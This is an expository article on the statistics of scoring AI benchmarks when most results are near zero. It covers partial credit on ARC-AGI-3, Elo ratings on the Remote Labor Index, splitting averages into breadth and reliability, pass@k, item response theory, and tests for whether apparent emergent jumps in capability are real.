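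Partial scores from the same benchmark aren't always comparable. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% completion and a 53.3% partial score for its largest model, close to the results for Opus 4.8. But *RSIAgent* uses a later release of the benchmark and only 82 of the 108 tasks, so its averages aren't directly comparable with those in *Qwen-CUA*. It also counts one task as 0 because the set-up failed, which could lower its average completion and partial scores by up to 1.2 points each.

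### What 0.50% meant on ARC-AGI-3

Partial credit can make a low score hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goal the player has to work out without instructions. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the best model at the benchmark's release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The test for these models had only 55 games, so this score does not mean that the model won one game out of 200.

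The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how efficiently. If a typical successful human takes h actions to complete a level and the model takes a actions, the model gets (h/a)² for that level. It can get slightly more than 1 by beating the human, but a cap on each game's score prevents this from making up for unfinished levels. Later levels count more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. The evaluators stop a model once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the human, so a model that completes the level right at that limit gets 4% of the credit for it.

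Very different performances could therefore lead to a score of about 0.50%:

| Possible performance in 55 five-level games | Score |
|---|---|
| First level of 4 games, with as many actions as a human | 0.48% |
| First level of 17 games, with twice as many actions | 0.52% |
| First two levels of 34 games, with five times as many actions | 0.49% |
| All levels of 1 game, with twice as many actions | 0.45% |

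The first three rows include no completed games, so an evaluator needs the number of completed levels and the number of actions for each to tell the rows apart. Passing a first level is weaker evidence of ability than passing a later one, because first levels are deliberately easy. Random play wins the first level of one public game about once in 355 tries.

Squaring the efficiency can produce a misleading jump. A model that halves its actions gets four times the credit, as long as it still uses at least as many as the human. The model in the third row could go from 0.49% to about 7.9% by halving its actions twice, without completing a single new level. The ARC Prize Foundation rewards efficiency because it wants to measure how efficiently a system learns, but the number of completed levels is a better measure of whether models can solve more of the games.

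### Ranking work that isn't good enough

Checkpoints work badly when quality is hard to define in advance. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and data analysis. They tried detailed scoring rubrics but found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, so human evaluators instead judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent's *automation rate*, the share of projects that passed, was 2.5%, or about six projects.

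To distinguish agents so close to the floor, Mazeika and colleagues also showed evaluators two agents' work on the same project and asked which was closer to completing it. If both had completed it, the evaluators compared overall quality. The researchers used these choices to calculate *Elo* ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning. They set the human freelancers' rating at 1,000.

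Direct comparisons are more sensitive than completion counts because they also use failed projects. If one agent completes six of the 240 projects and another completes three, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.5. On the Elo scale, doubling such a low automation rate corresponds to a lead of about 120 points, or 2 to 1 odds of winning a comparison. The better agent would win about 160 of 240 direct comparisons, which would almost never happen if the two were equally good.

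But a higher rating doesn't mean a client would accept the work. An architectural model with two missing walls may beat one with four missing walls every time, even though both are useless to the client. The rating is linked to acceptable work through comparisons with humans, in which agents rarely succeed. Six successes in 240 projects are compatible with an automation rate from 0.9% to 5.4%, which puts the best agent about 500 to 810 points below the human rating.

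Mazeika and colleagues observed in 2025 that agents were steadily moving towards higher automation rates, and the best rate has since risen from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports intermediate results of 4.17%, 6.3% and 8.3% for other models. The leader, Claude Fable 5, was scored on only 218 of the 240 projects, but its rate would still be 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes the rise to newer models.

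Forecasting the size of the rise would have been much harder. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% corresponds to a gain of about 350 Elo points. Even an evaluator who had predicted this gain exactly in October 2025 would have had only about six successes to connect the rating to the automation rate, so the forecast for July 2026 would have ranged from about 6% to 30%.

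## Averaging scores when most of them are zero

Evaluators usually combine a model's results on each task into one score, most often a plain average. On a hard benchmark, that average mixes how many tasks the model can solve at all with how often it solves those tasks.

### Breadth and reliability

The average success probability is the product of two factors:

average = breadth × reliability

*Breadth* is the share of tasks with a success probability above zero, and *reliability* is the average success probability on those tasks. Health researchers use the same split for counts with many zeros. *A Simulation Study of the Performance of Statistical Models for Count Outcomes* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates average drinking in a population as the share of people who ever drink times the average among them.

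Multiplying breadth by reliability gives the two invented models average scores of 0.10 × 0.2 = 2.0% for Model A and 0.12 × 0.6 = 7.2% for Model B. This 3.6-fold gain combines a 1.2-fold increase in breadth with a 3-fold increase in reliability, so reliability accounts for ln 3 / ln 3.6, or 86%, of the gain on a log scale. Anyone who tracked only the share of tasks never solved would see almost no progress, because it falls only from 90% to 88%.

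The log scale is useful here because breadth's contribution in percentage points depends on the order of the changes. Breadth adds 0.4 of the 5.2 points if it rises before reliability and 1.2 if it rises after. On the log scale, its share is 14% in either order.

The claim "reliability triples" also compares Model A's ten tasks with Model B's twelve. If the twelve include the ten, success has tripled on each of those ten. If the two sets don't overlap, Model B fails all ten of Model A's tasks and solves twelve others, so no task's success probability has tripled. An evaluator can check this by comparing the models on the tasks that both solve.

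With real data, the split also depends on the number of attempts, because an evaluator can't count a task as solvable until the model passes it. This table shows the expected results for the two models:

| Attempts per task | Tasks passed at least once (A, B) | Pass rate on those tasks (A, B) | Share of the gain that seems to come from reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, 7.2 | 100%, 100% | 0% |
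| 5 | 6.7, 11.9 | 30%, 61% | 56% |
| 10 | 8.9, 12.0 | 22%, 60% | 77% |
| 20 | 9.9, 12.0 | 20%, 60% | 85% |
| Unlimited | 10, 12 | 20%, 60% | 86% |

With one attempt per task, the whole gain seems to come from solving more tasks, although most of it comes from solving the same tasks more reliably. Twenty attempts per task are enough to tell the two apart here only because neither model has any tasks that it solves very rarely.

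If the question is whether the new model is better, it makes sense to test the average first and use the split to explain the result. Zhou and colleagues compared several statistical tests on simulated clinical trials with many zeros. When a treatment moved both factors in the same direction, a zero-inflated model detected the effect more often if it tested the overall average than if it tested the factors separately. They simulated counts of drinks, so the result is only a rough guide for benchmarks.

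### The same two models under other summaries

| Summary | Model A | Model B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success probability | 2.0% | 7.2% | 3.6 |
| Pass@10 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 1.3 |
| Pass^5 | 0.003% | 0.93% | about 290 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Pass@10 mostly measures breadth. Given ten attempts, Model A solves 89% of its solvable tasks at least once, so Model B's higher reliability makes little difference. As k grows, the ratio of Model B's score to Model A's falls towards 1.2, the ratio of their breadths. Pass^5 depends heavily on reliability, because the model has to pass five times in a row. The ratio for pass^k is 1.2 × 3^k, so it triples with each extra pass required.

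The median is 0 for any model that can solve fewer than half the tasks, so it doesn't reflect any progress before that point. With one attempt per task, the median then jumps from 0 to 1, which is another false threshold. The geometric mean multiplies the success probabilities of all 100 tasks and takes the hundredth root, so a single zero makes the result zero, even if the model always solves the other 99 tasks.

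Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose a measure that doesn't require choosing a single summary. *Cover@τ* is the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ. For τ above 0, it is 10% for Model A up to τ = 0.2 and 12% for Model B up to τ = 0.6, then zero beyond those points. The area under the curve equals the average success probability. For each of these two models, that area is a rectangle, so the average is breadth (the height) times reliability (the width).

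Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For pass@10, half the weight falls on values of τ below 6.7%. By a similar calculation, half the weight for pass^5 falls on values above 87%. Neither metric is much use for detecting a model's improvement from 20% to 60% on its solvable tasks.

### When breadth and reliability move in opposite directions

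Suppose Model C never solves 95 tasks and solves each of the other five with probability 0.4. Its average is 2.0%, the same as Model A's, so an evaluator who saw only the average would see no difference between them. But Model C can solve only half as many tasks as Model A, though it solves them twice as reliably. Its pass@10 is 5.0%, compared with 8.9% for Model A, while its pass^5 is 16 times as high.

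Dragoi and colleagues trained the same language model on mathematics with two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and GSPO. On problems that differed from the training problems, the average success rates were almost equal, at 17.9% and 18.0%. But the GRPO model solved 22.7% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, compared with 20.3% for the GSPO model. The order was reversed for problems solved at least four-fifths of the time, with 12.0% for GRPO and 15.4% for GSPO.

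Training can also raise the average while reducing breadth. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation. In RLVR, a model writes a small group of answers to each problem, and the method reinforces the correct ones. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 92% chance of containing no correct one, in which case there is nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's answers less varied, and it may stop producing the rare correct answer. In Zhou's experiments, the losses were concentrated on problems the model rarely solved, as the explanation predicts.

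Breadth can fall without a loss of ability, though. In one set of probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues used, the test answers took only 30 different values, and the model they started from solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. Guessing randomly among those values has a 97% chance of solving any given problem within 100 attempts. For tests like this, breadth should count only tasks that a model solves clearly more often than guessing would.

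### Replacing zeros with a small constant

The geometric mean is the exponential of the average logarithm, and zero has no logarithm. One workaround is to replace every zero with a small constant c. For Models A and B, the ratio of the geometric means is then about

1.105 × c^(−0.02)

| Constant c | Model A | Model B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.35% | 1.63% | 1.21 |
| 0.0001 | 0.021% | 0.028% | 1.33 |

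A constant of 10^(−50) would give a ratio of 11. The data are the same each time, so the size of the improvement is arbitrary. The exponent, 0.02, is the difference in breadth. If both models had solved the same number of tasks, the constant would have cancelled out.

Economists have the same problem with earnings, which are zero for people without work. They often use log(1 + Y), where Y is earnings, and read the result as a percentage change. Chen and Roth (2022) prove in *Logs with zeros?* that if a policy changes the share of people with zero earnings, this method can produce an effect of any size, depending on the unit of money. They also repeated the analyses in recent papers from a leading economics journal that had used a similar function. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as when switching from dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than 100%.

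The constant can reverse a ranking. Suppose Model D solves each of 14 tasks with probability 0.1, which gives it an average of 1.4%, about a fifth of Model B's. With c = 0.0001, Model B's geometric mean is 8% higher. With c = 0.000001, Model D's is 1.5% higher. *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) explains that a very small constant puts most of the emphasis on whether each value is above zero. The geometric mean then depends mostly on how many tasks the model has any chance of solving.

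Chen and Roth suggest several alternatives. An evaluator can take the ratio of the plain averages, which is 3.6 here, or report breadth and reliability separately. Separate reporting is easier for benchmarks than in economics because two AI models can attempt the same tasks, whereas an economist sees what a person earned with a training course or without it, not both.

A third option is to state explicitly how much a newly solved task is worth. The choice of constant sets this value implicitly. Going from never solving a task to solving it 20% of the time counts as a 20-fold improvement with c = 0.01 and a 2,000-fold improvement with c = 0.0001.

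### Dropping unsolved tasks

Another way to get rid of the zeros is to leave out the tasks that produced them. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with Humanity's Last Exam in *FUSE*, when they tested methods for choosing the best of 50 answers to a question. They removed 394 questions that needed images from the original 2,477 and requested 100 answers to each of the remaining 2,083 from Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They kept the 649 questions that had at least 50 usable answers and at least one correct answer. On those questions, a single answer was correct 52.1% of the time.

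This was a sensible choice for their purpose, because when none of the 50 answers is correct, every method of choosing between them fails, and the question can't help to compare the methods. But 52.1% is the model's average on only the 649 questions that remained, not its score on the exam. If the model had failed every question that Lee and colleagues filtered out, its average on the 2,083 questions would have been 52.1% × 649 / 2,083, or 16.2%. The true figure is probably higher, because some questions were removed for having too few usable answers, and the model may be able to solve some of those.

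A comparison between two models depends on whether the evaluator drops the same tasks for both. Suppose Model B can solve 12 tasks, including all 10 that Model A can solve. If the evaluator drops only the 88 tasks that neither can solve, the averages become 16.7% for Model A and 60% for Model B. The ratio is still 3.6, but the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 43. If the evaluator instead drops each model's own unsolved tasks, the averages are 20% and 60%, which no longer reflect the two extra tasks Model B can solve.

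Dropping each model's own zeros can also make a better model look worse. Suppose a successor to Model A still solves each of the original ten tasks with probability 0.2, and solves each of ten new ones with probability 0.05. It is at least as good on every task, and its average over all 100 rises from 2.0% to 2.5%. But its average over the tasks it can solve falls from 20% to 12.5%.

Using the same attempts to choose the tasks and to score them adds a further bias. A task with a 1% success probability has a 39% chance of at least one pass in 50 attempts. If only tasks with at least one pass are kept, this task's average pass rate when it is kept is 2.5%, because every set of 50 attempts with no passes has been excluded.

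### Ratios from a near-zero base

A rise from one pass in 100 attempts to three in 100 triples the score. But with so few passes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the new model's true success rate to the old model's runs from about 0.24 to more than 150, so the new model could even be worse. If the old model had no passes, the ratio of scores would be infinite or undefined. Model A gets no passes in 11% of evaluations with one attempt per task.

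More tasks reduce this uncertainty, but they don't make a ratio near zero easy to interpret. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) warn in *Humanity's Last Exam* that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". In their tests, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Grok 2 3.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. The highest of these scores is about 1.7 times the lowest, but the gap between them is only 1.9 percentage points.

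Chance alone can't easily explain the gap between 2.7% and 4.6%, because with 2,500 questions the difference of 1.9 points has a standard error of about 0.5. But the models may have gotten their correct answers by guessing. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with five or more options, so a model that guessed at random on those and failed everything else would average at most 4.8%. All four models scored less than that.

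Judged by these scores, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 1.7 times as good as GPT-4o. But if guessing contributed two percentage points to each score, the remaining scores are 2.6% and 0.7%, a ratio of 3.7. The ratio therefore depends on how much guessing contributed, which can't be determined from the total score. Scoring the short-answer questions separately would help, because models rarely guess those correctly.

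Phan and colleagues are also cautious because they had rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, and they attribute the remaining correct answers partly to inconsistent guessing. Their caution applies less to o1, which scored 8.0%, well above what guessing on the multiple-choice questions could produce.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A plain average also gives every task the same weight, however hard it is. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, instead estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from the same table of results. In its simplest version, the *Rasch model*, a model with ability θ passes a task of difficulty b with probability

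P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. A common extension multiplies b − θ by a separate slope for each task, because some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

If models attempt each task several times, the basic version assumes that the attempts are independent. A *beta-binomial* version allows repeated attempts to succeed or fail together more often than independent attempts would, as Buran and Čadek found they do. Repeated failures are then weaker evidence that the task is hard for the model. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can find known security flaws in software, compared the two versions. The beta-binomial version predicted held-out results much better, by 155 units of log-likelihood (standard error 21). Adding a slope for each task didn't help.

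Neither version can estimate the difficulty of a task that every model fails. Suppose 24 models, all with ability 0, attempt a task once each. The probability that all 24 fail is 5% if the task's difficulty is 2, 65% if it is 4, and 99.9% if it is 10. Higher difficulty always fits the failures better, so the best estimate is infinite. For the same reason, a model that fails every task has an estimated ability of minus infinity.

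According to *TopicResponse* (2016), some Rasch programs delete tasks that nobody solves, while others adjust the count by a small number, which brings back the problem of the arbitrary constant. A more principled approach is to put a prior on the difficulties. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses priors because language model evaluations have many tasks and few models, so estimates without priors are usually unstable. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also uses them, because it estimates a difficulty and a slope for every task from the results of only 24 models.

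A prior always gives a finite answer, but for an unsolved task, the answer depends mainly on the prior. This table uses the same 24 failures and a bell-shaped prior centred on 0, and shows the most plausible difficulty for three widths of the prior:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated difficulty | Success probability, ability 0 | Success probability, ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 9% | 68% |
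| 3 | 4.0 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.25% | 5% |

All three estimates are compatible with 24 failures, but they lead to very different forecasts for a future model with an ability of 3, which might solve the task most of the time or hardly ever. The choice of estimate matters much less for ranking current models, since a task they all fail gives almost no information about which is better.

Difficulty is also undefined for a task on which stronger models do no better than weaker ones. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a slope of zero for 3,697 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the slope is slightly above zero, the estimated difficulty can be extremely large even though the predicted success rates are stable. A very high estimated difficulty may therefore mean only that the task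 doesn't separate stronger models from weaker ones.

The evaluator can also estimate the prior from results on other tasks. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does this for 57 mathematics problems by fitting one beta distribution to a model's success probabilities. If the distribution has parameters a and b, the estimate for a problem with no passes in m attempts is a / (a + b + m). For a task that Model A failed in all ten attempts, the beta distribution that matched its unsolved tasks earlier gives an estimate of 0.43%, compared with 8.3% from a uniform prior.

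This works only if the model solves some of the tasks. If it fails all of them, the fit keeps improving as the estimated success rate approaches zero. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* restricts the logarithms of a and b to between −12 and 12, so on a benchmark with no passes, the result would depend on those limits and on where the software stopped searching.

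## Testing whether a jump in a score curve is real

A score curve shows the results of several models in order of size, training budget or date. A smooth improvement can produce a curve that stays near zero and then shoots up. People often conclude from such a curve that a new ability has appeared, but that claim needs a test.

### The emergence score

The researchers behind BIG-Bench proposed a number for how sudden an improvement is. They called it *breakthroughness*, and it is also known as the *emergence score*. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formula as

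(highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

where a step is the change in score from one model to the next. The result is negative if the highest score comes before the lowest. A single huge step barely affects the median, so a curve with one big leap among small steps gets a high value.

| Scores in order of model size | Emergence score |
|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 4 |
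| 5%, 10%, 20%, 90% | 8.5 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 90% | infinite |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 1% | infinite |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | undefined |

The formula doesn't work when most of the steps are zero. In the fourth row, three of the four steps are zero, so the median is zero and the score is infinite. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a single pass by the largest model is enough to cause this. A rise from 20% to 90% scores only 8.5, so any cut-off above 8.5 would classify that rise as ordinary and the single pass as emergent.

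An infinite emergence score can easily arise by chance. If five equally good models each attempt 100 tasks once, with a 0.2% chance of passing each task, their score will be infinite about 10% of the time.

BIG-Bench's companion measure, *linearity*, uses the mean instead of the median, so it stays finite, but it gives the third and fourth rows the same value, 2. Neither measure accounts for the number of tasks, so neither can show whether a jump is larger than chance would produce.

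### Why floor data seem to contain a breakpoint

A more formal approach is to fit the scores with a straight line and with a curve that is flat up to a breakpoint and rises after it. If the second fits much better, the analyst reports a breakpoint.

When scores are near the floor, the second curve almost always fits better. For example, five models evenly spaced on the horizontal axis might answer 20-step questions with step accuracies from 0.70 to 0.90. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model with step accuracy q succeeds with probability q^20, which rises smoothly.

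| Step accuracy | Success probability | A possible result on 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 0 passes |
| 0.75 | 0.32% | 0 passes |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 0 passes |
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 4 passes |
| 0.90 | 12% | 12 passes |

The first three models all score 0 in about 21% of evaluations, including the one in the table. A line that stays at zero until halfway between the third and fourth models, then rises by 8 points per model, goes exactly through all five scores, so a standard test that treats the breakpoint as one extra constant would give a p-value of zero. A perfect fit of this kind happens in about 18% of evaluations of these models, even though the underlying curve has no break.

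More tasks wouldn't help. Even if the analyst knew the exact success probabilities, the same test would still give a p-value of about 0.012, because the true curve bends upwards and a straight line fits it badly. The test rejects the straight line, which was never a plausible description of scores that can't fall below zero, but it doesn't show that the bend is abrupt.

A separate problem is that choosing the breakpoint from the data makes the ordinary p-value too small, because the calculation doesn't account for the search. Suppose five models are equally good and have enough passes for the usual formulas to work. An analyst who decides in advance to compare the first two with the last three will find a significant difference 5% of the time, but one who tries all four possible breakpoints and reports the best will find one about 15% of the time.

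Statisticians have developed tests that account for having searched for the breakpoint. Diabaté, Nuel and Bouaziz (2024), in *Change-point detection in regression models for ordered data via the max-EM algorithm*, use the best fit over all possible breakpoints as their test statistic. They say that its exact distribution is extremely difficult to derive, so they use approximations that assume large samples, with a different formula when one side of the breakpoint has fewer than about 100 observations. The approximations gave the correct rate of false positives in their simulations. But a benchmark with scores near zero can have thousands of attempts and only a few passes, so even a large sample may contain too little information for the approximations to work.

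### Simulating a smooth curve

It is safer to find out by simulation what a smooth curve would produce on the same benchmark:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the pass counts.
2. Fit a curve with a breakpoint at each possible place, and record the largest improvement in fit.
3. Simulate many new sets of pass counts from the smooth curve, and repeat the first two steps on each.
4. Take as the p-value the share of simulations in which the improvement is at least as large as in the real data.

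The fit should use the *binomial likelihood*, which is the probability of getting the observed numbers of passes. For a model with success probability p and c passes in n attempts, this is C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c), and the likelihood for the whole curve is the product over all the models. Unlike a least-squares fit to percentages, this method accounts for the fact that a model with a 0.5% success probability will often get 0 passes in 100 attempts.

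The *logistic* curve is a convenient smooth curve in which the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by the same amount from each model to the next. It suits this example well because the true log-odds rise by between 1.2 and 1.4 at each step. If the claim is that small models lack an ability, a natural breakpoint curve has a success probability of exactly 0 before the breakpoint and follows a logistic curve after it.

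For the result in the table (0, 0, 0, 4 and 12 passes), the best logistic curve predicts averages of 0.02, 0.09, 0.5, 2.6 and 12.7 passes. The breakpoint curve matches the counts exactly, and twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two curves is 1.9. In data simulated from the logistic curve, the first three models would all score 0 about 54% of the time, and a breakpoint at least this strong would appear about 11% of the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.11, which is weak evidence of a break. The usual formula for one extra constant gives 0.17, which is too large here rather than too small. This is another reason not to rely on the formula with so few passes.

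A p-value of 0.11 isn't evidence that the curve is smooth, either, because the result could easily have been the same if the first three models had no chance of passing. The simulation shows only that 100 tasks are too few to tell whether the jump is real.

### More tasks and another metric

Suppose the test had 1,000 tasks and the scores were again 0%, 0%, 0%, 4% and 12%. The improvement in fit would be ten times as large, at 19, and a smooth curve would produce three zeros in a row in about 0.2% of simulations. The emergence score would be 4.2 in both cases, close to the 4 that a perfectly steady rise would give.

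The five models in the example would not get those scores on a test of 1,000 tasks. The third would pass about 12 on average, and its chance of failing every one is about 1 in 100,000. A larger test therefore helps distinguish the two explanations. Models below the supposed breakpoint will pass some tasks if the improvement is smooth, and none if they really lack the ability.

A small p-value shows only that this particular smooth curve is wrong. Success can rise smoothly but faster than a standard formula allows, as in the accelerated emergence that Hu and colleagues found with PassUntil. Before claiming a break, an analyst should also try a smooth curve with an extra bend. Five models may be too few to tell a bend from a break, in which case the solution is to test models of intermediate size.

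Rescoring the same answers by counting wrong steps requires no new answers from the models. The five models average 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 wrong steps per answer, which is a straight line. With 100 answers per model, the standard error of each average is at most about 0.2, so even this small test would show steady progress at the model sizes where exact match gave only zeros.

A steady rise in partial credit doesn't rule out a real jump in ability. Suppose the three smaller models always fail the last step because they lack a skill that the two larger ones have. The average number of failed steps would then be 6.7, 5.8, 4.8, 3 and 2, with an unusually large drop between the third and fourth models. A careful analyst might notice that drop in a 20-step task. In a 200-step task, random variation in the other 199 steps would probably hide it, even though the missing skill made it impossible for the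 smaller models to pass. Partial credit should therefore include a separate score for any step that all the smaller models fail.

### A tipping point in training loss

The "mirage" paper by Schaeffer and colleagues attributes the reported jumps mainly to the choice of metric. If the metric were the whole explanation, the jumps should disappear when researchers use a continuous metric, which changes a little when a model's probabilities change a little.

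Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this on more than 30 language models that they trained from scratch, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They plotted scores against *pre-training loss* rather than model size. Pre-training loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text. It depends on both model size and amount of training, so a small model trained for longer can have the same loss as a larger one trained for less time.

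Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

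Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but it was still worse than a model would get by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%, which scores 0.75 on their version of the scale, where lower is better. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5. Switching from always choosing A to the uniform guess therefore improves the Brier score a lot, even though the model still can't identify the right answer.

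They make the same objection to the experiment in which Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps disappear by using the Brier score. They think only the largest model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks. If so, the smooth improvement among the smaller models would reflect less misplaced confidence rather than more ability. This objection depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the Brier score, so it is plausible but unproven.

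Low resolution is unlikely to explain the tipping point on MMLU. The test has 14,042 questions, so an accuracy of 25% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and a gain of two points would have been clear. The evidence for a tipping point on GSM8K is much weaker. Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, which can hide steady progress on multi-step problems. Scores rose very consistently as the loss fell (a rank correlation of −0.975), but not in a straight line. That pattern fits both a smooth upward curve and a breakpoint.

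Continuous metrics can have a floor too. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. A model that can't yet connect an answer with its letter may give A, B, C and D equal probability however much it knows about the subject, so the probability of the correct letter would stay at 25%. But Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start, which counts against the format as a full explanation. They suspect that MMLU improved later because its questions are harder.

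The finding therefore contradicts the claim that a discontinuous metric creates every jump, at least for two examinations and this family of models. It does not show that the ability arrived suddenly, because scores climbed gradually after the tipping point and the curve only changed direction there. Evaluators also can't apply the loss value of 2.2 to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that larger models will have further tipping points.

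### Two clusters of training runs

Most score curves include only one training run for each model size, but training is partly random. A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different models.

Random variation between training runs can create a jump by itself. Suppose that each run either learns a skill or doesn't, and that the chance of learning it rises steadily over five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With one run per size, 57% of curves would show a single clean jump from failure to success. The jump could fall between any two adjacent sizes, so another team repeating the experiment might report a different threshold. In another 41% of curves, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

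Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers. The models trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers with 40. The researchers trained 200 models of each size, which differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The researchers could make the score curve jump or rise smoothly by choosing which seeds to use.

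The most common result jumped at a particular model size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity needed for the task. There was therefore a real threshold, but it was at a smaller size than the one at which most runs began to succeed.

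Exact match could have exaggerated the gap between the clusters, so they also found the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over answers. The clusters remained. This measure is a fair check because the highest loss always lies between the average loss per token and the total, so it can't shrink towards zero with length as q^L does. Being continuous wouldn't be enough, since q^20 is continuous too. Because the clusters remained under this measure, they are good evidence that the trained models really differed.

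Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture.

| MMLU questions in the training mixture | Results on MMLU |
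|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All runs around 25% or higher |

Guessing on a test with four options would give 25%, so the scores near 0% in this experiment mean that the model failed to answer in the required format. With the 10% mixture, the MMLU losses also formed separate clusters, and a formal test rejected the hypothesis that they had a single peak (p < 0.001). The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around 25% or higher in every run on that mixture.

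This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training loss determines ability. Across 80 seeds, the language models' training loss formed one smooth cluster while their MMLU results formed several, so models with similar training losses had very different abilities. The discrepancy may arise because Du and colleagues trained complete models on trillions of tokens, whereas Zhao and colleagues damaged existing models and retrained them on a narrow mixture. Training loss may predict the typical result of a long run but not which cluster a short one ends up in.

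The clusters are mixed evidence for the claim that jumps are artefacts of measurement. They show that a jump between two individual models can be real under a continuous metric, but the model size at which it appears may depend on the random seed, so it isn't necessarily a fixed threshold.

How often this happens in the largest models remains uncertain. The addition models were tiny, and the language models had random variation in only two layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study of several training runs in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially.

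An evaluator needs many runs to detect a small cluster of successful ones. If one run in ten learns the skill, it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. Few developers can afford to train a large model that many times. They can repeat the training at smaller sizes near the supposed breakpoint. If they don't, they should describe the jump as a result from single runs. Fine-tuning is a cheaper way to test the claim that small models lack the capacity for a task. Zhao and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both cite research in which training specifically on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than usual.

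### Looking inside the model

Following one model during training gives the clearest evidence of a real jump. Barez and colleagues describe research on *induction heads*, parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains A B C and later A B, an induction head uses the first A B to make C more likely. In the models studied, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training.

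The researchers measured the benefit by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. This difference is continuous and has no pass mark, yet it changed abruptly in the same period. They also changed the models' design so that induction heads could form more easily. The abrupt change then came earlier in deeper models, and single-layer models gained an ability that they otherwise never developed. Since the metric stayed the same, a scoring artefact would not explain these differences.

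Even so, a sudden change in behaviour doesn't require a sudden change in every part. In other controlled experiments that Barez and colleagues review, many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. Small networks that learn modular arithmetic show a similar pattern, known as *grokking*. Their accuracy on new problems stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply, but the mechanism that solves the problems grows gradually during the plateau. Their jump in accuracy is real, but the plateau is misleading because the score doesn't measure this earlier progress.

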